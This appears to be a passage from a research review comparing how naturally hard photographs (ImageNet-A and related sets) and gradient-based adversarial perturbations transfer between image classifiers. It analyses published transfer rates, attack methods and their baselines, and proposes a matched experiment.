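If newer models have mostly solved ImageNet-A, do the photographs that still fool them also fool other models? The closest to an answer comes from ImageNet-Hard, a test set built by Taesiri and colleagues. They took pictures from several existing test sets and made 324 versions of each, zooming in or out by different amounts and centring on different places. They kept a picture only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified all 324 versions. People then removed many pictures with doubtful labels, leaving 10,980.

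The pictures fooled other models. Ordinary networks with no connection to CLIP had transfer rates of 92.7% (AlexNet), 85.3% (ResNet-50) and 81.5% (ViT-B/32). The best model in the comparison, a version of EfficientNet-L2 that takes pictures 800 pixels wide, misclassified 61.0% of them, compared with only 11.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

The models most similar to the filter did worst. The version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes slightly larger pictures misclassified 98.0%. Taesiri and colleagues also tested 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and none reached 16% accuracy. A large OpenCLIP model did about as badly as a plain ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50 is much weaker on most of the sets the pictures came from. Some of ImageNet-Hard's difficulty is therefore probably specific to CLIP-like models. DenseNet-121's result gave no sign of a similar effect in ImageNet-A.

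However, ImageNet-Hard is poor evidence about natural hard photographs. It includes sketches, artistic renditions and photographs with artificial fog, snow or noise. At most about 116 of its pictures can have come from ImageNet-A, because CLIP recognised the other 98.45% of that dataset's photographs in at least one of the 324 versions. Taesiri and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of the final set still has label problems. Even if EfficientNet-L2 misclassified all of those pictures, it would still be wrong on about 54% of the rest.

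The baseline error is also high. Before any filtering by CLIP, the ResNet-50 that Taesiri and colleagues used misclassified 64% of ObjectNet, a source set of household objects in unusual positions, and 77% of the sketches. The 85.3% transfer rate may therefore be only modestly above baseline. A better test would filter a large pool of new, unaltered photographs with a 2025 model, have people check the labels, and then try the photographs on models trained in other ways.

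### Are the objects just small, cluttered or off-centre?

Many ImageNet-A photographs show a small animal or object in a busy scene. Most classifiers shrink a photograph and crop it to a central square of about 224 by 224 pixels, which may leave very little of a distant bird. The set might therefore test whether a network can find the object more than whether it can recognise it.

Li and colleagues found some support for this. They noticed that the backgrounds in ImageNet-A tend to be larger, more cluttered and more unusual than those in ImageNet. They also made heat maps for 100 random photographs, showing the areas that contributed most to a network's prediction. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, these areas didn't overlap the object.

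They then turned classifiers into object detectors, which propose regions of a picture and classify each one separately. This raised ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet, from 5.85% to 22.31%. Larger input pictures alone had raised it only to 7.43%, so most of the gain came from the detection method, which also benefited from training on boxes drawn around objects.

Volunteers also cropped the photographs by hand, drawing a rectangle around each object. The results were as follows:

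| Model | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Transfer rate after cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 74.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% | 70.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 65.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 50.7% |

Cropping removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. It classified 16.94% of them correctly, compared with 25.17% of the enlarged crops. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to the removal of the background and the other eight mainly to size.

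The split is less certain than it looks, because this ResNet-50 started at zero accuracy. The filter had kept only photographs that such a network got wrong, so almost any change to the pictures could only raise its score. The 29-point gain of ResNeXt-101 is better evidence that framing matters, because that model played no part in the filtering.

Taesiri and colleagues found a similar effect without anyone marking the objects. They enlarged each photograph and kept its centre, which raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69%. They suggest that some of the progress on ImageNet-A may come from models learning to zoom in on the centre.

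Framing explains only part of the failure, though. Two thirds of the cropped photographs still fooled ResNeXt-101, and half fooled EfficientNet-B7, a strong network for its time. Taesiri and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 36 framings of each photograph and counted a success if it classified any of them correctly. It still failed on 44% of ImageNet-A, compared with fewer than 6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

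Li and colleagues filtered the cropped photographs again, removing those with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 could now recognise. They then restored enough background for the object to fill a typical share of the picture. The 3,286 remaining pictures, called ImageNet-A-Plus, still fooled ResNeXt-101 86.6% of the time and EfficientNet-B7 63.7% of the time.

They also tested people on 600 of these pictures. Two people who had first passed a test on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 79.5% and 76.7%, well above the networks but below the 90% human accuracy estimated for ImageNet-A. There were 47 pictures that both people missed. The networks also tended to do worse on the pictures that people missed, so some of the networks' shared failures come from pictures that are hard for people too.

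The objection bears more on why failures transfer between models than on how often they do. A photograph of a distant fox that people can label is still a natural hard photograph, and a model that misclassifies it still fails. But networks that all shrink the picture lose much of the same detail, so they can fail on the same photographs without having learned the same misleading patterns. For ResNeXt-101, better framing fixes roughly three in ten of the failures, and the rest need another explanation.

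### Do models agree on the wrong class?

All of these results count a failure as transferred if the second model is also wrong, even if its wrong label differs from the first model's. If one network labels a candle a jack-o'-lantern and another labels it a goblet, that counts as a transfer, but they probably haven't made the same mistake.

How often different models make the same mistake on natural hard photographs is poorly measured. Hendrycks and colleagues report only each model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, not whether different models gave the same wrong answer. The best evidence comes from Hacohen and colleagues, who recorded what share of their 27 ResNet-50s gave the most common answer to each ImageNet photograph. The networks gave nearly the same answers even when they were wrong. On photographs of indoor scenes from another dataset, whose classes were absent from the training data, they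 agreed less than on ImageNet photographs but more than chance would predict. But all 27 networks had the same design and training data, so the results don't show whether a ResNet and a transformer would agree.

Models may agree less on ImageNet-A because its choice of classes and its cap on repeated confusions removed many of ResNet-50's most common mistakes, which other models may well share. Even a single network can be inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers labelled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

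A proper measurement would count how often two models assign the same wrong class to photographs they both misclassify, adjusting for pairs of classes that any classifier would confuse.

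## How often do gradient-crafted perturbations fool other models?

The earliest figures come from MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues split its 60,000 training pictures in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They changed each test picture just enough for one network to misclassify it, and tried the altered pictures on the other two.

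Perturbations computed on the first network fooled the second network, trained on the same half, 26.2% of the time and the third network, trained on the other half, 5.9% of the time. The third network misclassified 2.1% of the unaltered pictures and 2.4% of pictures with random noise of about the same size as the perturbations, so the perturbations did transfer to it, but the effect was small.

Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 16 brightness levels to about 25, without changing their direction. The transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the larger size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. Two networks with no training pictures in common can therefore share a weakness, but a perturbation may have to be larger to fool the second network than to fool the one it was crafted on.

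In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested perturbations on ImageNet using three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations computed on one network fooled the others between 61% and 95% of the time.

These perturbations were large. Their root-mean-square size, an average that gives more weight to big changes, was about 23 brightness levels, while the common limit of 16 levels would have kept it at or below 16. Random noise of the same size fooled the networks 14% to 33% of the time, so general damage to the picture could explain some of the transfer, but not most of it.

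Targeted perturbations almost never transferred. The target model predicted the chosen class for 0% to 4% of the images, and for at most 5% when Liu and colleagues increased the average change to about 31 levels. They also submitted targeted images computed on VGG-16 to Clarifai, a commercial image classification service whose model and training data they did not know. By their own judgement, 57% of the images received labels unrelated to the true class, but only 2% received labels close to the chosen one.

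### Transfer within and between model families

Su and colleagues extended the comparison to 18 models, or 306 ordered source-target pairs. Untargeted perturbations computed in repeated steps transferred close to 100% of the time between networks of different depths within the DenseNet, ResNet and VGG families, but often much less between families. Because of this difference, they suggested that an attacker could work out a hidden model's architecture by checking which source models' perturbations fool it.

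The rates of nearly 100% require a very large perturbation, however. The limit in the main comparison is 0.3, probably on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Su and colleagues state that scale only for two other attacks, but on a scale of 0 to 255, 0.3 would be less than one brightness level. On the 0-to-1 scale it is about 77 levels, nearly five times the common limit of 16. A colour value of 120 could end up anywhere from 43 to 197, and most people would notice such a change at once. Su and colleagues also tested limits of 0.2 and 0.1, the smaller of which is still about 26 levels. Transfer fell as the limit fell, but it remained easier within a family.

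The rates for weak target models may also include ordinary errors, because Su and colleagues do not say that they removed photographs the target model already misclassified.

The two VGG networks were the exception to the family pattern, because their perturbations transferred well to all the other models under every attack. Su and colleagues suggest this happened because later designs were developed from VGG's plain stack of convolutions. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, perturbations from VGG-16 transferred about as well as those from ResNet-152, and each set fooled the other four networks about 85% of the time on average. ResNet perturbations also did not reliably transfer better to other ResNets than VGG-16's did. With only 100 photographs and such high rates, a moderate family effect would have been hard to detect.

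Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. Su and colleagues found that perturbations from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG.

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) found a similar asymmetry with a different kind of attack. They used a model's gradients to tune a small image filter, a three-by-three grid of numbers for each colour channel, and applied the same filter to every photograph. At the weaker of two settings, with an average change of about eight levels, the filter tuned on VGG-13 was 98% as successful against ResNet-50 as ResNet-50's own filter, but the ResNet-50 filter was only half as successful against VGG-13 as VGG-13's own. At the stronger setting, about 25 levels, the two figures were 102% and 93%, so a large enough change can evidently hide differences between architectures.

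### Why the smallest perturbations rarely transfer

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the source model. DeepFool, for instance, repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between the predicted class and another class lies, then moves the picture towards it. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, compared it with other attacks on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed the following perturbations on ResNet-50:

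| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Transfer to ResNet-18 | Transfer to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Repeated small steps, untargeted | 100% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 85.0% | 48.3% | 41.4% |

DeepFool's images rarely fooled even another ResNet, so perturbations don't always transfer within a model family. AlexNet was the hardest to fool, although it misclassifies nearly every photograph in ImageNet-A. Su and colleagues also found that AlexNet was the most resistant of their 18 models, and that NASNet, the most accurate, was the least resistant. A model that makes many errors on unperturbed images can therefore be relatively hard to fool with a perturbation.

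Liu and colleagues also found that smaller perturbations fooled other networks less often. When they used the same optimiser with much smaller steps, the average change was only 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels. These perturbations still fooled the source model every time, but fooled the other networks at most 16% of the time.

To see why, they plotted the predictions of all five networks around a single photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was the direction of VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction. The regions where the networks were correct had closely matching outer edges, so a large step in the gradient direction took the picture out of all of them. But VGG-16's region also had a small hole in it, and a tiny perturbation that moved the picture into the hole would fool VGG-16 and none of the others. The plot covers one photograph and one plane through a space with more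 than 150,000 dimensions, so it is only an illustration.

A larger change can also stop fooling a model that a smaller one fooled. When Liu and colleagues increased the change to another photograph along VGG-16's gradient, ResNet-152's prediction switched to wrong and back to right twice before staying wrong. In the same experiment on all 100 photographs, the average change had to reach about 81 levels before every photograph had a version that fooled both networks.

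#### Stronger optimisation can make transfer worse

An attack that is better at fooling its source model can be worse at fooling others. In tests by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a one-step attack crafted on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time, slightly more often than it fooled ResNet-50. An attack with ten smaller steps and the same perturbation limit fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time. Su and colleagues also found that attacks with fewer steps usually transferred better.

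The optimiser tunes the perturbation to the source network alone. Zhao and colleagues note that networks with similar accuracy can have very different decision boundaries, the surfaces that separate one predicted class from another. Following one network's gradient can therefore produce a picture whose loss is high only for that network. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training pictures that don't help with new ones. Here the picture is fitted to the source network, as a model is fitted to its training data.

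Extra steps do not always reduce transfer. Liu and colleagues' optimiser took 100 steps, and its perturbations transferred better than one-step FGSM perturbations of about the same average size. But their optimiser had no fixed limit on how much each colour value could change. Transfer therefore depends on the size and shape of the change as well as the number of steps.

### What raises the transfer rate?

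The most recent systematic comparison is the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. They used a ResNet-50 to perturb 1,000 photographs, limiting each perturbation to 16/255, and tested the perturbed photographs on networks of several designs. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified under six of the attacks. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
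|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum, with random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Search for flat regions (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Randomly varied transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

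The last five attacks perform almost equally well on the source model, but their transfer rates to ViT range from 7.5% to 90.6%. The models, the photographs and the limit are the same, so the difference comes from the attack. This means no single number can describe how well perturbations transfer, even for one pair of models.

Momentum is the simplest of the improvements. At each step, the attacker adds the new gradient to a running total of earlier ones and moves the picture according to the total:

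$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x^t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\Big).$$

Here $g_t$ is the running total and $\mu$ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing by $\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, gives every step's gradient the same weight. Directions that recur across steps build up in the total, while those that keep reversing largely cancel out, so the path depends less on quirks of the source model at any one point.

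Momentum raised the transfer rate to VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%, only slightly above the rate for a single step. Zhao and colleagues tested three momentum attacks with up to 100 steps, and all three reached their highest transfer rate within about ten. Further steps did not raise the rate and sometimes lowered it.

Input transformations work on a similar principle. Before computing each gradient, the attacker alters the picture, for example by resizing it and adding a border, but keeps its subject recognisable. This steers the optimisation towards perturbations that survive such changes and away from ones that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels. Many of these attacks also average the gradients over several transformed copies. Other attacks search for flat regions, where the loss stays high when the picture changes slightly. A perturbation found there is more likely to keep working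 on another network whose boundary lies in a slightly different place.

Zhao and colleagues compared five input transformations on 5,000 photographs, using the same number of transformed copies for each attack. Random resizing and padding, the oldest of the five, transferred best in every case. More copies helped all five, so a newer method that uses more copies can look better than it is. In the 2026 benchmark, some newer methods beat plain resizing and padding, which reached 71.0% on VGG-16. But a version that averages gradients over several resized copies reached 93.1%, more than many later, more complicated attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several momentum attacks performed worse than methods published years earlier.

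#### Using several source models

An attacker can also compute one perturbation on several source models. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool one more. For a targeted attack, they lowered the loss

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(t \mid x),$$

where $p_i(t \mid x)$ is the confidence of source model $i$ in the chosen class $t$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. They used four of their five networks as sources, with equal weights, and tested the images on the fifth.

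Untargeted images crafted using several source networks fooled the fifth network 94% to 100% of the time, despite a smaller average change (about 17 levels, compared with 23 for a single source). Targeted transfer rose from at most 5% to between 11% and 46%. These targeted perturbations averaged about 31 levels, but single-source perturbations of that size had failed, so most of the gain must come from using several sources.

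Related models probably account for some of this transfer. The chosen class transferred 38% to 46% of the time when the fifth network was a ResNet and the other two ResNets were among the sources. It transferred only 24% of the time to VGG-16 and 11% to GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives among the sources. Clarifai, which was outside this group of networks, gave 18% of the targeted images computed on four networks a label close to the chosen class, compared with 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone.

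Other researchers leave the attack alone and modify the source model, for example by making it slightly resistant to perturbations.

### From a convolutional network to transformers

Vision transformers process images very differently from convolutional networks, so testing them helps show how widely a weakness is shared. In the 2026 benchmark, every attack in the table fooled transformers less often than convolutional networks. The standard repeated attack, computed on ResNet-50, transferred to VGG-16 nearly five times as often as to ViT, the hardest of the four transformers to fool. PiT misclassified 11.7% of the images from this attack, and Visformer misclassified 14.4%.

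Better attacks narrowed the gap considerably. OPS, the strongest in the benchmark, fooled all four transformers more than 90% of the time. It failed on 9.4% of images for ViT, compared with 1.2% for VGG-16, so the difference in architecture does not reliably prevent perturbations from transferring at this limit. All the perturbations in the table come from one convolutional network, so these results do not show how well perturbations computed on a transformer would fool convolutional networks.

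An attack that transfers better to convolutional networks can transfer worse to transformers. One attack in the benchmark, P2FA, disrupts important features in the source network's intermediate layers. It fooled VGG-16 97.9% of the time but ViT only 43.7%. An attack that mixes the picture with restyled versions of itself fooled VGG-16 less often (90.2%) and ViT more often (56.7%). The reason may be that ResNet-50 shares more of its intermediate features with VGG-16 than with ViT, but the benchmark did not test this.

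The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker and does not subtract errors on the original photographs. This makes little difference for ViT, whose baseline error is unlikely to be much above its 7.5% error rate under the weakest attack. It matters more for the adversarially trained model that Wang, Ge and colleagues included as a defence. That model misclassified 40.0% of the one-step images, 39.7% of the repeated-step images and 40.6% of the images made with momentum. These rates are so similar that most of the errors would probably have occurred without any perturbation. OPS raised the error rate to 60.9%, so it probably added about 20 percentage points.

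### Which wrong classes do the target models predict?

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong classes target models predict for 289,244 transferred images from their study of starting photographs.

In 71% of cases, the perturbation changed the target model's prediction from the correct class to one it had ranked second to fifth for the unaltered photograph.

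The wrong class was also often a close relative of the right one:

| Group | ImageNet classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected if all wrong classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Errors are naturally more likely to stay within a large group, but group size explains only a small part of the pattern (last column). Errors stayed within their group less often for manufactured objects than for living things. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many apparent successes are plausible misclassifications, such as confusing one brown dog with another. ImageNet-A largely excludes such confusions.

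The attacks aimed to make the source model predict a random wrong class, but most of the target models' errors were ones they had already been close to making. In these cases, the perturbation was much better at pushing the target model away from the right class than towards the chosen one. This fits the findings of Liu and colleagues and Su and colleagues, who both observed that targeted attacks transferred poorly.

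The attacker's aim can still affect how serious the mistakes are. Shamsabadi and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes into 11 broad groups, such as dogs, birds and vehicles. Their untargeted repeated attack on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-18 on 12.7% of the images but moved only 5.2% of all the images into a different group, so about six in ten transferred errors were fairly minor. When they aimed the repeated attack at the class to which ResNet-50 gave the lowest probability, it fooled ResNet-18 on 17.3% of the images and moved 11.2% of all the images into a different group, so about two thirds of the transferred errors were serious.

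Goodfellow and colleagues reported that different models often give the same wrong answer to a perturbed image. Those experiments used datasets with only ten classes, where agreement is more likely by chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with untargeted perturbations computed on VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong class between 13% and 40% of the time. Agreement was highest between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and lowest between ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

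These rates are far above the 0.1% expected if every wrong class were equally likely, but that baseline is too low. Two networks with the same four runner-up classes would agree 25% of the time if each picked one at random. This is only a rough guide, since real networks have different runners-up and do not choose among them evenly. Still, much of the agreement could come from the networks confusing the same similar classes, even if the perturbation did not push them towards any particular one.

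Some perturbations produce a wrong class that has nothing to do with the photograph. When Warnecke and Rieck used a slightly larger filter at its weaker setting against ResNet-50, the network classified 39.1% of the images that fooled it as "window screen" and no more than 1.6% as any other class. At the stronger setting, the most common wrong classes were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The filter may leave a fine pattern that resembles a mesh, in which case the network would be responding to something visible in the altered picture.

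## Which transfers better when both are tried on the same models?

The transfer rates so far come from separate experiments that used different models, starting pictures and definitions of failure. To compare natural hard photographs with perturbations directly, researchers would have to try both on the same models.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that ImageNet-A photographs transfer to unseen classifiers like perturbations do. They revised this in the 2021 version, writing that most perturbations transfer only within the source model's family, while the filtered photographs transfer to every family tested.

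The ImageNet-A paper measured how well its photographs transfer, but for perturbations it relied on Su and colleagues, whose 18 models were all convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier. Su and colleagues also counted minor confusions, which ImageNet-A largely excludes. The word "most" also allows for a large exception, since perturbations from the VGG networks transferred well to all the other models.

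Later results weaken the claim about perturbations. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the best attack computed on a ResNet-50 fooled each of the four transformers more than 90% of the time. Transfer between model families is also a matter of degree for both kinds of image. ImageNet-A photographs fooled DeiT-base less often than they fooled a new ResNet-50.

### Generated images with features of a wrong class

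Collins and colleagues came closest to testing natural hard photographs and perturbations on the same models. They generated images meant to resemble such photographs and compared them with two perturbation attacks on nine models. Their method, NatADiff, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of 200 steps, while a text prompt steers what appears.

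Collins and colleagues attribute many natural failures to spurious cues. For example, ResNet-50 predicts "snowplow" for an ImageNet-A photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks, and the bus and the snowbanks affected this prediction most. NatADiff is designed to generate pictures with such cues. To make a tiger that a classifier mistakes for toilet paper, it steers the picture mostly towards "tiger" and partly towards "toilet paper and tiger".

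At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise to remove. NatADiff changes this estimate to

$$\hat{\eta} = \eta_0 + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap t} - s\,\beta\, g.$$

Here $\eta_0$ is the estimate without a prompt, $v_y$ is the change in it when the prompt names the true class $y$, and $v_{y \cap t}$ is the change when the prompt names both $y$ and the wrong class $t$. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the source classifier's log confidence in $t$, scaled to length one, and $\beta$ is the noise level at that step. Collins and colleagues set $\omega$ and $\rho$ to 7.5 and $\mu$ to 0.2, so the true class gets a weight of 6 and the combination 1.5. The strength of the classifier guidance, $s$, starts at 50 for ResNet-50.

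NatADiff computes the gradient from the classifier's average output on several transformed copies of the picture. This weakens fine pixel patterns that fool only the source model and favours visible features. If the finished picture doesn't fool the source model, the process is repeated with a stronger push towards misclassification, for up to five attempts in all.

The wrong class is random in the targeted version, while in the untargeted version it is the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, according to CLIP. In both versions, any wrong answer counts as a success. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per run and compared them with photographs perturbed by PGD and by AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. The table gives the share of images that each target model misclassified when ResNet-50 was the source.

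| Target model | Unaltered photographs | PGD | AutoAttack | NatADiff, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.9% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 72.1% |
| Inception v3 | 7.6% | 11.8% | 13.3% | 68.3% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 3.0% | 4.9% | 3.9% | 65.3% |
| Adversarially trained Inception | 5.8% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 66.8% |
| ViT-H | 10.9% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 45.3% |
| MaxViT | 3.8% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 64.1% |
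| Swin-B | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| DeiT | 7.4% | 8.2% | 8.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of these eight | 5.7% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 64.3% |

All three attacks fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 99% of the time. The published averages include those results, which raises PGD's average from 7.3% to 17.6% but NatADiff's only from 64.3% to 68.2%.

Compared with the unaltered photographs, PGD raised the error rate by 4.2 percentage points on Inception v3 and not at all on ViT-H. NatADiff raised it by 60.7 points on Inception v3 and 34.4 on ViT-H. Across the eight target models, the average increase was 1.6 points for PGD and 58.5 for NatADiff.

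### How many generated images would fail anyway?

The unaltered photographs are the right baseline for PGD but not for NatADiff, whose images are not made from photographs. A diffusion model prompted for a Norfolk terrier may draw some other terrier, and a classifier that correctly identifies the other breed then counts as fooled. The right baseline for NatADiff is the error rate on images generated without guidance from a classifier. Collins and colleagues do not report it, but two of their other experiments allow a rough estimate.

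They also tested an earlier method that adds a classifier's gradient to the same diffusion model but does not steer towards a combination of classes. They say its images differ from unguided ones by little more than a small perturbation. With random wrong classes, these images fooled the other eight models on average 31.4% of the time when the source was ResNet-50, 34.5% for Inception v3 and 34.2% for ViT-H. The source model hardly mattered, and small perturbations barely transferred in the same experiments, so most of these errors would probably have occurred without the gradient. This suggests a baseline of about 30%.

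The other experiment used NatADiff with much weaker guidance from the classifier. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50, the source model, 38% of the time and the other eight models 33% of the time on average. Each rate comes from only 50 images, so it could easily be off by ten points, but the result is consistent with the first estimate.

Relative to each model's baseline on the earlier method's images, NatADiff added 33.3 points for Inception v3, 19.5 for ViT-H and 32.9 on average. That is a little over half of the gain measured against photographs, but still far more than PGD's 1.6 points. It may be an underestimate, because some of the earlier method's errors may really have transferred from ResNet-50.

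#### Do people still see the intended class?

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 images each, made with ResNet-50 as the source. Participants saw the true class in 91% of cases, the intended wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. So up to 9% of the images may be mislabeled, and a classifier that disagrees with such a label isn't necessarily wrong.

The check covered only 148 easily recognised classes, because untrained people struggle to tell dog breeds apart. But untargeted NatADiff steers each picture towards a similar class, which for a dog will often be another breed, so people did not check the images whose labels are most doubtful. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that choosing similar classes can produce subtle errors.

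The targeted version is less prone to this problem because its wrong classes are chosen at random. It fooled the other eight models 51.8% of the time on average, about 20 percentage points above the estimated baseline.

Features of the wrong class account for only part of that rate. When Collins and colleagues set $\mu$ to zero, which removes the prompt naming both classes, the average fell by five points to 46.7%. When they kept that prompt but stopped averaging over transformed copies, the average fell by nine points to 42.4%. Raising $\mu$ to 0.5 increased the average to 65.9%, but some of the resulting pictures showed both objects, or only the wrong one.

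It is also unclear how closely the images resemble natural hard photographs. Collins and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of pictures using a neural network's internal features and is lower when they are more alike. The distance from ImageNet-A was 95.9 for untargeted NatADiff, 94.7 for the unaltered photographs and 77.3 for targeted NatADiff. By this measure, the untargeted version, which transferred best, was no more like ImageNet-A than the unaltered photographs were, while the targeted version was closer.

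#### Stronger perturbations would have done better

Collins and colleagues ran PGD and AutoAttack with default settings and did not report a perturbation limit for either. Neither attack was designed to transfer. OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, used the same source model and fooled Inception v3 98.7% of the time.

The two sets of results are not strictly comparable because the photographs and some of the models differ. But 98.7% is so far above NatADiff's 68.3% that NatADiff's advantage over PGD does not show that it beats perturbations in general.

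### Real photographs and perturbations in the same detectors

NatADiff's images are artificial. Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) used real photographs in *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*. They tested whether a detector, a network that labels images as ordinary or adversarial, would recognise natural hard photographs after being trained on perturbed images, and vice versa. They did not test transfer between classifiers.

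The researchers took 3,000 pictures each from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus, the cropped version by Li and colleagues. They also perturbed 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, using a VGG network as the source. The unaltered validation photographs served as the ordinary images. They built detectors from five convolutional networks, training them on half of each set and testing them on the other half.

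The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five. Each score is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so a detector that guesses would score 50%.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A-Plus | 91–97% |
| PGD | FGSM | 97–99% |
| ImageNet-A | PGD | 52–58% |
| PGD | ImageNet-A | 55–76% |

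Detectors trained on ImageNet-A recognised PGD images little better than chance. Detectors trained on PGD images did somewhat better on ImageNet-A, although the result varied a lot between networks. Agarwal and colleagues see a possible connection between the two kinds of image, but they found a closer connection between natural hard photographs and pictures whose colours or camera noise had been altered.

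But a detector can score well on ImageNet-A without recognising anything that makes classifiers fail. The ordinary photographs came from ImageNet and the hard ones from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, so the detector may have learned to tell the two collections apart. A control set of easy photographs from the same sites would have tested this. The high score on ImageNet-A-Plus is also unsurprising because that set consists of crops from ImageNet-A.

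Collins and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues' work as evidence that natural failures get past common defences, including image transformations. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested only detectors, and those trained on ImageNet-A were right about 88% of the time on the two natural sets. Their results support the narrower claim that a detector trained on perturbations is unreliable at detecting natural hard photographs.

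Collins and colleagues tested transformations on their own images by averaging ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale versions of each picture. This reduced PGD's success rate from 99.4% to 14.5%, but untargeted NatADiff's only from 99.3% to 96.6%. NatADiff's images evidently don't depend on a precise arrangement of pixels. Natural hard photographs probably don't either, since those in ImageNet-A still fooled the filter networks when cropped.

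Some benchmarks test the same classifiers on both real photographs and perturbations. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents one, ARES-Bench, with four real-world test sets and a range of attacks, and notes that few others cover both. ARES-Bench is designed to compare how robust different models are. Comparing how well photographs and perturbations transfer would also require selecting the photographs and computing the perturbations on the same source model.

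### An experiment that would match the two

None of these studies tests hard natural photographs and perturbations on the same models with matched baselines and selection. Such an experiment is feasible with existing models.

The researchers would start with a large pool of new photographs, all from the same places, and have people check the labels. The classes should be distinct enough that confusing any two is a serious error. The source model would classify each photograph once, and those it got wrong would be the natural failures. They would not also have to fail on ten crops or with low confidence, because a stricter filter would select photographs that are hard in general. The researchers would perturb the photographs the model got right, using both a plain iterative attack and one designed to transfer, at limits such as 4/255 and 16/255.

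Natural failures would still tend to be harder photographs. To correct for this, researchers could measure each photograph's difficulty by counting how many models misclassify it, using only models that are neither sources nor targets. They would then make the comparison among photographs of similar difficulty.

Suppose that, within one difficulty group, the target model misclassifies 20% of the photographs that the source model classifies correctly. This is the baseline for both kinds of image. If the target misclassifies 35% of the photographs that the source gets wrong, its error rate is 15 percentage points above the baseline. If it misclassifies 50% of the perturbed versions of the correctly classified photographs, its error rate is 30 points above the baseline. In a real experiment, these two differences would be directly comparable.

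The results without the correction for difficulty would also be worth reporting, because they show how often each kind of image transfers in practice. The comparison should use each model as the source in turn, since images can transfer more often from one model to another than in the opposite direction.

### Searching for photographs or computing perturbations

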